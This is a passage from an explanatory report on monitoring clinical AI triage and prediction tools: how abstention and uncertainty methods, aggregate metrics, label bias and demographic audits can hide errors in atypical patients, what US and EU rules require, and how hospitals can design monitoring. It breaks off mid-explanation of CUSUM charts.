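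Methods that try to even out coverage across patient groups differ in how long their lists of answers are. On MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset, Zhong and colleagues found that a single threshold gave 90.8% coverage overall, but coverage in groups defined by race, sex and insurance was on average 27 points away from 90%. A method that protected every combination of these attributes increased the average list from 1.2 answers to 2.8, and the average gap was still about 20 points. The task appears to have had only three possible answers, so these lists ruled out almost nothing. Their own method, which learns from the data which patients can share calibration, reduced the gap to 0.8 points with an average of 1.1 answers. They measured the gap only across race, sex and insurance, so it could still be large for atypical presentations.

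Separate thresholds can make predicted ranges less reliable in small groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined predicted ranges for the course of Alzheimer's disease. Ranges calibrated on everyone missed the true outcome too often in 44% of high-risk groups, compared with 71% for ranges calibrated within each group. In one rare group, calibrating within the group made the range a fifth as wide, and it still missed too often.

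Large groups can be protected with much less change to the size of the prediction sets. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) found that coverage was 90% overall but only 82% in patients with few missing measurements. Staff may have measured these patients more often because they were sicker. Calibrating separately within two groups, based on which measurements were missing, roughly halved the largest coverage gap and changed the size of the sets by less than 1%.

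### Declining to answer

A system that abstains gives no answer when a case is uncertain, and a clinician decides alone. Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, used conformal prediction to add a "Don't know" answer to a model that predicts disposition at triage. They developed it on 560,486 emergency visits and tested it on 56,000.

| Confidence required | "Don't know" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
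|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 74% | 95% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 88% | 99% |

At a department with 28,000 visits a year, the strictest setting would leave about 26 patients a day without a prediction. The predictions for the remaining patients all met the 90% confidence requirement, but the model still missed 12% of the patients in this group who had the target outcome, presumably admission.

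Abstention can also help typical patients at the expense of atypical ones. In an invented example, tool B is wrong for 3% of typical patients and 43% of atypical ones, and it now gives no answer when its confidence is low. When an atypical patient's record looks like indigestion, the tool is confident and wrong. Its confidence is low when the record suggests heart trouble, so it gives no answer for the atypical patients it more often gets right.

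| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,500 | 500 |
| Errors without abstention | 285 (3%) | 215 (43%) |
| Patients passed to clinicians | 900 | 180 |
| Tool's errors in the remaining patients | 57 (0.7%) | 175 (55%) |

The tool's overall error rate among the patients for whom it answers falls from 5% to 2.6%, but its error rate in atypical patients rises. If clinicians are wrong about 10% of the typical patients they receive and 30% of the atypical ones, total errors fall from 500 to 376, while errors in atypical patients rise from 215 to 229.

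Clinicians might do worse than that, because the patients deferred to them are not a random sample. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* points out that harder cases are more common among deferred patients, so its method recalibrates the lists of possible diagnoses for these patients separately.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model abstain when it is uncertain can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as average accuracy improves. Abstention worked well for models that were already equally accurate in every group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a further risk that if a model's uncertainty is concentrated in an underrepresented group, it will abstain more often for that group, whose members will then get less of any benefit the tool provides.

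Models also make confident errors on real intensive-care data. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that identify patients' conditions and found that having them abstain on uncertain cases could make performance substantially worse. The models often had low confidence in correct predictions and high confidence in wrong ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data, and standard performance metrics did not show this problem.

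Abstention works better when the model is less confident about difficult cases. In the liver tumor study, deferring the 30% of scans on which one model was least confident reduced its rate of complete failure from 28.8% to 7.2%. Two thirds of the deferred scans showed small tumors, which are harder to outline. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* found that a model's accuracy rose from 68% to 85% when it answered for only the quarter of digestive-tract images on which it was most confident, but it still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter.

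Learning to defer also takes the clinician's ability into account. The system estimates how likely the model and the clinician each are to be wrong about a patient, and gives the case to the clinician if the model is more likely to be wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes this as a routing problem in which the fallback is usually a human expert. To train such a system, a hospital would need past cases with the model's answer, the clinician's own answer and the true diagnosis.

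For the woman with nausea, both estimates would come from patients with similar records, most of whom actually had indigestion. The model and the clinician would both appear reliable, so the system would be unlikely to defer.

A hospital can also pass uncertain cases to a second program. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a language model evaluated 19 possible conditions, including heart attack, when COMPOSER's risk score fell in an uncertain range. It therefore matters whether the language model's own confidence is reliable.

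### Confidence in language models

A language model's stated confidence may be almost meaningless, although asking for it is the easiest way to measure confidence. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy never exceeded 0.124. Grok's stated confidence was 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini's was 9 on 84.0%. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested models on breast cancer images. In one condition, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but their stated confidence averaged 67.6 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

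Claude's stated confidence did better in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, where it was associated with whether the diagnosis was correct. The study still warns against treating high confidence as reassurance, because a confident diagnosis could be wrong. The weakest results above come from older models, and stated confidence may be more informative in newer ones.

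Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. The breast cancer article cites earlier research on open-ended clinical cases, in which such measures had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for telling correct answers from wrong ones. These measures are useful, but many wrong answers still have high agreement.

Clustered errors are especially likely to pass this check. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma patient described by symptoms alone in 15 of 16 responses, so high agreement would have made the wrong advice look reliable. It undertriaged the ketoacidosis patient with test results in 5 of 16, and that disagreement could have prompted a nurse to look again. (The 16 prompts differed slightly, so they were not exact repeats.)

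A model can also decline to answer, but few do so when they should. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed information from medical questions to make them ambiguous. Human raters judged most of the missing details essential. The models rarely abstained without good reason, but often answered when they should have abstained. This matters at triage, where ECG and blood test results are usually not yet available. According to a review of such findings in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), abstention is almost unrelated to accuracy, so a hospital can't assume that a more accurate model will be better at abstaining.

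### Which patients can these methods flag?

These methods have a good chance of flagging patients whose records are visibly unusual or contain conflicting evidence. Examples include a child at a hospital for adults and a feverish patient with a slow pulse. A community hospital's detector might flag the transplant recipient if her record lists her three immunosuppressants. Complex patients are easier to flag than atypical ones because their conditions and treatments are often in the record. A flag means only that the training data contained few similar patients, and the model may still be right.

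These methods are unlikely to flag the woman with nausea. Her triage record is ordinary, and the model's answer is correct for most patients with the same record. The same is true of an older man whose only sign of sepsis so far is tiredness. A better novelty score would not help either patient, but an ECG or a blood test might.

A hospital that knows its model misses heart attacks without chest pain could order an ECG for every older patient with diabetes and unexplained nausea, whatever the model's score or confidence. The hospital can write that rule only after someone discovers which patients the model is missing.

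## Why do routine performance figures miss the problem?

Hospitals mostly judge a model by figures for all patients combined, such as its overall error rate or AUROC. These figures barely change when the model gets worse for a small group. They also depend on recorded outcomes, which tend to be least reliable for the patients the model misses.

### A small group barely changes the average

Suppose that 5% of a department's patients are atypical. A model is wrong for 10% of them and for 3% of typical patients. Then more patients start taking a drug that hides the usual signs, and the error rate in atypical patients doubles to 20%. The overall error rates are:

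before: 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 10% = 3.35%

after: 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.85%

The overall rate rises by only half a percentage point, because a group's errors count in proportion to its share of visits.

Whether the hospital notices depends on how many labeled visits it has, meaning visits for which it knows the correct answer. Let p₀ be the usual error rate, which the hospital knows from long experience, and p₁ the new one. The number of labeled visits it needs is about:

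n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives the hospital an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the rise if it is real.

| | All patients | Atypical patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before | 3.35% | 10% |
| Error rate after | 3.85% | 20% |
| Labeled visits needed | About 8,400 | About 70 |
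| Time to collect them at 28,000 visits a year | 110 days | 18 days |
| Extra errors by then | 42 | 7 |

The change is much harder to detect in the overall rate when the atypical group is smaller. If 1% of patients were atypical, the hospital would need about 186,000 labeled visits to detect it, which would take more than six years. If the hospital tracked atypical patients separately, it would still need only about 70 of them, who would arrive within three months.

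Few hospitals know their usual error rate precisely. If this hospital compared two periods instead, it would need about 17,200 visits in each, or about 160 atypical patients in each.

The overall error rate can hide a change in the model's performance no matter how many visits it covers. Suppose a software update doubles the error rate in atypical patients from 10% to 20% but lowers it in typical patients from 3% to 2.5%. If 5% of patients are atypical, the overall rate stays at about 3.4%, and the hospital could reasonably conclude that nothing has changed. The hospital could also conclude that the model had got worse when it hadn't, because the overall rate would rise to 3.84% if the model stayed the same and the share of atypical patients grew from 5% to 12%.

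AUROC dilutes a small group's results in the same way. Suppose that 7% of heart attack patients are atypical, and the model ranks them against patients without heart attacks no better than chance. If its AUROC for the other 93% is 0.92, its overall AUROC is:

0.93 × 0.92 + 0.07 × 0.50 = 0.89

An AUROC of 0.89 would look good in most published comparisons.

Measuring atypical patients separately solves the dilution problem, but finding 70 of them can be hard. If the hospital wants to know how often the model misses heart attacks, all 70 must have had one. At the rate in the German series, the hospital would have to see about 1,000 heart attack patients to find 70 with neither chest discomfort nor breathlessness. A small department could take years to see that many.

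### Missed diagnoses count as correct answers

The calculations so far assume that the hospital knows the right answer for each visit, but it usually knows only what its staff recorded. If another hospital later diagnoses a heart attack in the woman with nausea, the first hospital's performance report still counts her low score as a correct negative.

Medical statisticians call it verification bias when researchers check a test's accuracy only in patients selected for a more definitive test. Schubert and colleagues trace the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. A hospital has the same problem if it evaluates a model only on patients with known outcomes. If it instead assumes everyone else was healthy, it counts some of the model's misses as successes.

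The size of the bias depends on how many of the model's missed cases clinicians diagnose. In the earlier example, the AI misses 40 of 100 patients who have a heart attack without chest pain. Clinicians who judge independently diagnose 28 of those 40. If trusting the low score causes them to miss half of those 28, they diagnose only 14. The example assumes that everyone the AI flags gets the right tests and that no undiagnosed patient returns to the same hospital.

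| | Clinicians judge independently | Clinicians are often swayed |
|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, diagnosed by clinicians | 28 | 14 |
| Never diagnosed at this hospital | 12 | 26 |
| Heart attacks in the hospital's records | 88 | 74 |
| AI's true miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| AI's measured miss rate | 32% | 19% |

The AI looks much better in the second column because clinicians have stopped catching its errors. The hospital's report shows an improvement even though more than twice as many patients go undiagnosed.

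Counting patients who return would find only some of these errors. The disputed American estimate of diagnostic error included a Spanish hospital where about 96% of the errors were in patients who did not come back within 72 hours.

Clinicians also influence when an outcome enters the record. Yang and colleagues point out that an event's recorded time may reflect suspicion, testing and paperwork as well as the illness. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 1 p.m. and orders tests, the model alerts at 2 p.m., and the patient meets the recorded definition of sepsis at 5 p.m. The model's warning time, measured from the recorded event, is three hours, even though the doctor suspected sepsis an hour before the alert. Checks for leaked data will not reveal this, because the model used only information available at the time.

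Routine performance figures mostly describe patients whose illness staff already suspect. If staff don't suspect an illness, they may never record it, and the model's failure to detect it then isn't counted as a miss.

### Treatment can make a good alert look false

When staff act on a deterioration alert, they can change the outcome that the hospital uses to judge the alert. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organizations run AI systems, notes that treatment after a high-risk prediction can prevent the event that would have shown the prediction was right.

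Suppose an alert fires for 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without prompt treatment. Staff respond and prevent 30 of those deteriorations. The record shows 20 correct alerts and 80 false alarms, so the positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 50%. A hospital that raised the threshold to reduce these apparent false alarms would prevent fewer deteriorations.

Unlike missed diagnoses, treatment makes the model look worse than it is. The two errors will not reliably cancel out. Treatment can also hide a difference between groups. In a hypothetical example, treatment works better for typical patients, perhaps because staff respond faster when the signs are obvious.

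| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would deteriorate without treatment | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, patients with an alert | 80 | 60 |
| Deteriorations that treatment prevents after an alert | 60 | 20 |
| Recorded deteriorations with an alert | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded deteriorations without an alert | 20 | 40 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Measured sensitivity | 50% | 50% |

The model misses twice as many atypical patients as typical ones, yet its measured sensitivity is the same in both groups. Even a hospital that reported the two groups separately would see no difference in sensitivity.

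Treatment distorts performance figures most when it can prevent the outcome being predicted, such as cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care. The distortion is smaller for a disease that is already present, since treating a heart attack doesn't change the blood test result that confirmed it. But when a hospital uses confirmed diagnoses as labels, the labels depend more heavily on who was tested. Yang and colleagues treat the effect of treatment as a causal problem, because performance figures measure how well a model predicts outcomes under the care that patients actually received.

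### Some outcomes arrive late

Other labels are correct but take time to become available. If a hospital counts heart attacks and deaths within 30 days, a department with 28,000 visits a year always has about 2,300 recent visits without a final label.

The delay in labels adds to the time needed to detect a change. In the first example, about 18 days of visits would include enough atypical patients to detect it, but the last of their labels would arrive on day 48. By then, the model would have made about 18 extra errors. A hospital that watched only the overall rate would not detect the change until about day 140, after more than 50 extra errors.

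Early labels also make the model look more accurate than it is. If staff find a heart attack during the visit, they record it that day, but one they miss may be discovered a week later or never. A month-end performance report will therefore count some of the model's misses as correct negatives, and the figures will stay wrong unless somebody recalculates them.

Hospitals can get labels sooner by extracting them from documents they already produce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports to compare with an imaging model's predictions. When the two disagree, hospital staff can inspect the case. According to the review, the extracted labels may be wrong. They also exist only for patients who had a scan, which limits their use for finding patients whom nobody thought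 to scan.

### Why an audit by age, sex and race can pass

Many hospitals also check whether a model performs equally well in different demographic groups. These audits can reveal discrimination that an overall figure could hide. But if errors cluster in patients with a particular presentation, the audits will reveal this only if that presentation is much more common in one group than another.

Return to tool B, which is wrong for 3% of typical patients and 43% of atypical ones. Suppose that 6% of women and 4% of men are atypical, and that the tool's error rate depends only on presentation. The tool is wrong for 5.4% of women and 4.6% of men. The general rule is:

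gap between women and men = difference in the share who are atypical × difference in error rates

Here, the gap is 2% × 40 points, or 0.8 points. An audit that allows a gap of 2 points would pass the tool. Even an audit that allows no gap would need more than 9,000 women and 9,000 men to have an 80% chance of detecting this one in a one-sided test.

Comparing error rates by age can reveal more. If 15% of patients over 80 are atypical, compared with 2% of those under 50, the error rates are 9.0% and 3.8%. Auditors would probably find that gap but might attribute it to age itself. The tool works well for most people over 80, so lowering its alert threshold for all of them would cause many unnecessary alarms. It also wouldn't help younger atypical patients.

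The demographic audit of version 2 of Epic's sepsis model has this limitation, since it did not separate complex patients from the rest.

Errors in the labels also distort demographic audits. If a hospital discovers a smaller share of its missed heart attacks in women than in men, the model will appear more accurate for women than it is.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a fairly thorough monitoring system. Every model has a label that lists its intended patients, known ways of failing, and performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and how the scan was taken. If a model breaches its limits, the platform tests it again without showing its output to clinicians, and returns to an earlier version if the problem persists. Clinicians can also mark an answer as wrong and correct it, which could expose a cluster of errors that none of these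 categories captures, but they can do so only when they recognize the error.

Age and sex have their own fields in the record, so it is easy to audit performance by either. Auditing by presentation is harder because the absence of chest pain, for example, may be recorded only in a nurse's free-text notes or not at all.

The argument against relying on demographic audits rests mostly on arithmetic. There seems to be no published example of an emergency model that passed such an audit while its errors clustered in patients with particular presentations. The closest evidence comes from work on hidden stratification in medical imaging, which found that models did much worse on some clinically important subsets of cases than on others with the same label.

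### How many hospitals test their models?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. The table shows what those hospitals said about testing.

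| | At least a few models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

An earlier study in *Health Affairs* was less reassuring, finding that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Much of the difference may come from how researchers counted. In the 2023 survey, 63% of hospitals said they had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% for bias, close to the *Health Affairs* figures.

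The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year, so testing seems to have become more thorough. But only about half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and the person who answered was typically the chief information officer, who may not know how good each test was. The results also cover every kind of predictive AI, including programs for billing and scheduling, so they don't show how many hospitals test their triage or sepsis models.

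Hospitals with fewer resources test their AI models less. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, hospitals that had bought their models were less likely to evaluate them than better-funded hospitals that had developed their own. This matters because a bought model may have been trained on patients quite unlike the hospital's own.

The published results include no separate figures for testing by patient complexity or presentation. A hospital could calculate AUROC every year, compare results for men and women, and truthfully say that it monitors its model and tests it for accuracy and bias, without ever counting errors in atypical patients.

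### What American regulators and accreditors ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI as medical devices. Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of that exclusion on January 6, 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the conditions. Broadly, the software must:

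- not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns such as an ECG;
- display or analyze medical information;
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
- let that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria is exempt from the FDA's device requirements both before and after sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The FDA's device rules therefore don't require anyone to monitor how it performs in practice, either overall or by patient complexity or presentation.

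The fourth condition depends on a professional being able to spot a bad recommendation by reviewing its basis. That is a weak safeguard for the woman with nausea, because a nurse who checked the reasons for her low score would find a normal pulse, a normal temperature and a common complaint, all accurate.

Arnold & Porter report that, under the 2026 revision, the FDA also does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency leaves undefined. Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a more deregulatory approach, including for some prediction software, whereas Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency has kept many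 of its existing policies.

Emergency software is more likely than most software to be regulated. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. A sepsis alert that requires action within the hour is therefore more likely to be regulated than a program that summarizes guidelines.

Even among AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, only 9% had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The agency has evidently not required such a plan as a general condition of sale, so it is very unlikely to have required every maker to plan for measuring errors in atypical patients.

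The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has more influence over how they use AI day to day. In September 2025, it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group that develops standards. The guidance calls for appropriate local validation and monitoring, but CHAI (2025) says each organization can interpret this flexibly. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding and list risk and bias assessment among its subjects.

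The Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI on June 1, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026). It covers five areas, including reducing risk and bias and monitoring safety and effectiveness. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it does not certify individual AI products. CHAI released playbooks at about the same time on topics such as risk assessment, data management and outside suppliers.

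The published outlines of the certification and the playbooks don't mention patient complexity or presentation. The detailed standards may be more specific, and a hospital could use its risk assessment to choose groups based on these factors. But certification is voluntary, so neither program requires hospitals in general to measure errors by group in this way.

### What the European Union will require

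The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them. Osborne Clarke explains that these include systems that triage emergency patients. Under draft guidelines from 2026, several AI modules that form a larger system may count as a single system, in which case one module that performs triage would make the whole system high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires suppliers to actively collect and analyze data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk, and to write a monitoring plan. This goes well beyond the American rules, but the article does not specify which groups of patients suppliers must examine or require separate error rates by complexity or presentation.

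The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template | September 2, 2027 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage | December 2, 2027 |
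| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The postponement covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets requirements for them. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has not been postponed. The duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

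Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a company first sells a triage model before December 2, 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to that model, including copies sold later. A private hospital could therefore install the model in 2029 without its supplier having to monitor it under the Act. Suppliers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, have until August 2030 to comply.

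The template could still lead suppliers to look at presentation or complexity, although the regulation's preamble describes it as voluntary. The Commission was originally due to write a binding template, but the EU removed that requirement, partly to let suppliers design monitoring that suits their own organizations.

The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to look for such errors. Under strict safeguards, it lets suppliers and hospitals use sensitive personal data, which in EU law includes health data, to detect biases likely to affect people's health and safety. A hospital could reasonably argue that missing heart attacks in patients without chest pain is one of these biases. However, the regulation states that it does not oblige hospitals to look for them.

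## What monitoring would detect it?

A hospital that wants to find clustered errors will mostly have to design the monitoring itself, since regulators and routine reporting rules don't require it. It will need several methods, because each one misses some errors. Reviewing a random sample of charts finds common errors but very few missed heart attacks, while tracing confirmed heart attacks back to the patient's arrival misses patients who were never diagnosed.

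### Choose the groups in advance

The hospital should choose its strata, the groups in which it will measure error separately, before it switches the model on. If it chooses them afterwards, it can easily find a group that looks bad only by chance.

For an emergency model, it is sensible to group errors by the patient's number of chronic conditions, age, immunosuppression and chief complaint, and by how much the record differs from the training data. Complexity may be the problem if errors concentrate in patients with three or more conditions, while rarity is more likely if they concentrate in the tenth of records that differ most from the training data. Recording the triage level as well lets the hospital compare equally ill patients.

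A hospital can't examine every combination of patient characteristics. Three bands for chronic conditions, four for age, two for immunosuppression, ten for complaint and two for distance make 480 groups. A department with 28,000 visits a year would average only 58 visits in each. It is better to examine each characteristic separately, then add a few combinations that clinicians have reason to worry about, such as older patients with diabetes and nausea.

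Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, show why monitoring by age and sex is not enough. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death within two weeks. Its performance was similar in men and women, but its AUROC was 0.86 in patients with circulatory disease, 0.77 in those with cancer, and 0.75 in a group made up mostly of palliative care patients. Some of that gap may be a case-mix effect, but an audit by sex alone would not have shown it.

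Finding no gap in a small group of patients may mean very little. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong characteristics, or because the group was too small. In their synthetic data, whether a gap reached statistical significance depended less on its absolute size than on how it compared with the smallest gap the test could detect. A hospital should report that smallest gap next to each result. For example, if the usual error rate is 5% and 340 immunosuppressed patients visit in a year, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reaches about 8%.

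### Start from the diagnosis and look back

To measure the tool's errors on heart attacks without chest pain, the hospital has to start from confirmed cases and look up the tool's output from when each patient first arrived.

Researchers already use this approach to find doctors' errors. Symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error (SPADE) links a disease to the symptoms that doctors tend to misread, such as stroke to dizziness. A hospital could adapt the look-back version to an AI tool like this:

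1. List everyone admitted with a confirmed stroke over the past year.
2. Find those who visited an emergency department with dizziness or another linked symptom in the 30 days before admission, and were sent home.
3. Subtract the visits that would have happened anyway. If 40 patients had such a visit, but only 8 did in a typical earlier month, about 32 visits were probably missed strokes.
4. Retrieve the tool's output from the earlier visit, or from the admission visit if there was no earlier one, and compare miss rates between strata.

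The pairing matters because a patient who came in with a sprained ankle two weeks before a stroke was probably not misdiagnosed.

*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014) looked back from stroke admissions in nine American states, using linked hospital and emergency records. According to the paper, such data lack clinical detail, so they can't show whether anyone made a mistake, or whether the misdiagnosis was preventable or harmful. *Factors Associated With Potentially Missed Diagnosis of Appendicitis in the Emergency Department* used the same approach with claims from one large private insurer. Such linked data can identify a patient who went to a different hospital the second time, as the woman with nausea did.

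Reviewing the earlier care of patients diagnosed with a few diseases would cover much of the harm. In the malpractice claims that Newman-Toker and colleagues reviewed, eight conditions accounted for 52% of serious harms from emergency diagnostic errors: stroke, heart attack, disease of the aorta, spinal cord compression or injury, clots in the veins, meningitis or encephalitis, sepsis, and lung cancer. A children's hospital would need a different list, with more infections and fractures.

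A hospital can detect a large cluster from a small number of cases. Suppose it confirms 300 heart attacks in a year, 21 of them in patients with neither chest discomfort nor breathlessness. The tool gave a low score to 8 of those 21 (38%) and to 8 of the other 279 (3%). The 95% confidence intervals run from about 21% to 59% and from about 1.5% to 5.6%, so a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

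The method can't find patients who were never diagnosed, and it doesn't count false alarms. It can also distort estimates of harm, because it includes missed patients only if they live long enough to be diagnosed later. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* treated an earlier emergency visit as a sign of possible error. Across all the conditions studied, patients with such a visit had fewer healthy days at home in the following month (13.5 against 15.0). But among patients with one type of bleeding around the brain, those with an earlier visit had more (10.4 against 7.7). This is probably because patients with the worst bleeds were diagnosed at once or died before they could return, rather than because a delay in diagnosis helped the others.

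### Review a weighted sample of charts

Chart review can find errors that never led to a later diagnosis, such as undertriage of a patient who recovered. To learn about a small group of patients, the hospital should review more of that group's charts than a random sample would include, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Take tool B, which makes 500 errors in 10,000 visits. The hospital doesn't know this, so reviewers check 200 charts from each group.

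| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 9,500 | 500 |
| Charts reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Errors found | 6 | 86 |
| Visits that each chart represents | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Estimated errors | 285 | 215 |

The estimates add up to 500. Without weighting, the 92 errors in 400 charts would give an error rate of 23%, when the true rate is 5%.

A simple random sample of 400 charts would include about 20 atypical patients. It would estimate the total number of errors slightly more precisely than the weighted sample, with a standard error of about 107 compared with 114. But its estimate of the error rate in atypical patients would have a margin of about ±21 percentage points, compared with ±5 for the weighted sample.

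The hospital must be able to identify a patient's group before it draws the sample. It can do that for patients who have nausea without chest pain, but not for patients whose heart attacks nobody has recognized. Chart review is also a poor way to find rare misses. If a tool misses 20 heart attacks in 28,000 visits, a random sample of 200 charts has only about a 13% chance of including any of them.

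Reviewers should judge each case before seeing the tool's answer. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend blinding auditors and cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. They also recommend reviewing random samples of unflagged cases and of cases in which the reviewer and the system agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

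Blinded reviewers can still disagree about what counts as an error. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. A hospital should have at least two people review some of the charts independently and report how often they disagree.

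Language models produce far more text than clinicians can review, so some hospitals and vendors use a second model, an AI judge, to grade the output. These judges may miss the errors that matter most in complex and atypical patients. Across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In a separate evaluation, judges asked to pass or fail answers passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians considered unsafe. A judge could easily pass an answer that never mentions a heart attack, so clinicians still need to review a random sample of the answers that the judge accepts.

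### Correct for patients nobody tested

Some records can't be used to tell whether the model was right, because nobody ordered the test needed to check. For example, a hospital may want to know how often a model is wrong about heart attacks but have troponin results for only some patients.

| | Chest pain | Nausea |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tested | 800 | 100 |
| Model's errors in tested patients | 40 | 20 |
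| Patients that each tested patient represents | 1.25 | 10 |
| Estimated errors in all patients | 50 | 200 |

The error rate among tested patients is 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. After weighting, it is 250 out of 2,000, or 12.5%. If the hospital wants to predict how the model would do at another hospital, where 70% of these patients have nausea, it can change the mix as well:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%

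*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) develops a more stable way to make both corrections at once. Weighting alone is unstable because a few tested patients with large weights can dominate the result. The method first predicts the model's error from each patient's record, then uses the weighted errors in tested patients to correct that prediction.

They tried it on intensive-care records from several American hospitals. With simulated outcomes, where they knew the true error, their method was the least biased at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. They also tested it on real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. For some of these outcomes, methods that ignored the different patient mix gave much lower error estimates than theirs, but they could not check which estimate was right.

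The correction assumes that the decision to test depends only on information in the record. If a doctor orders a troponin test because a patient looks gray, and nobody writes that down, the weights will be wrong. Ulichney and Coston found that every method they compared became more biased as such an unrecorded factor grew stronger. Schubert and colleagues' simulation of heart patients failed for the same reason. The correction also needs some tested patients of every kind, since no weight can make up for a group that nobody tests.

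A hospital can avoid both assumptions by testing a few patients at random. If it gave an ECG and a troponin test to one in 20 low-scoring patients with nausea, it would know each patient's exact chance of being tested. Some of those patients would have unnecessary follow-up, but the tests might also find a heart attack.

### Track errors as they accumulate

An annual audit could leave a new problem unnoticed for months. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates with every labeled case. Suppose the usual error rate in a stratum is 10%, and the hospital wants to know quickly if it doubles to 20%. The chart starts at zero and changes with each patient:

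- an error adds ln(0.20 / 0.10), or 0.69;
- a correct answer subtracts 0.12, because ln(0.80 / 0.90) is −0.12;
- if the total would fall below zero, it stays at zero.

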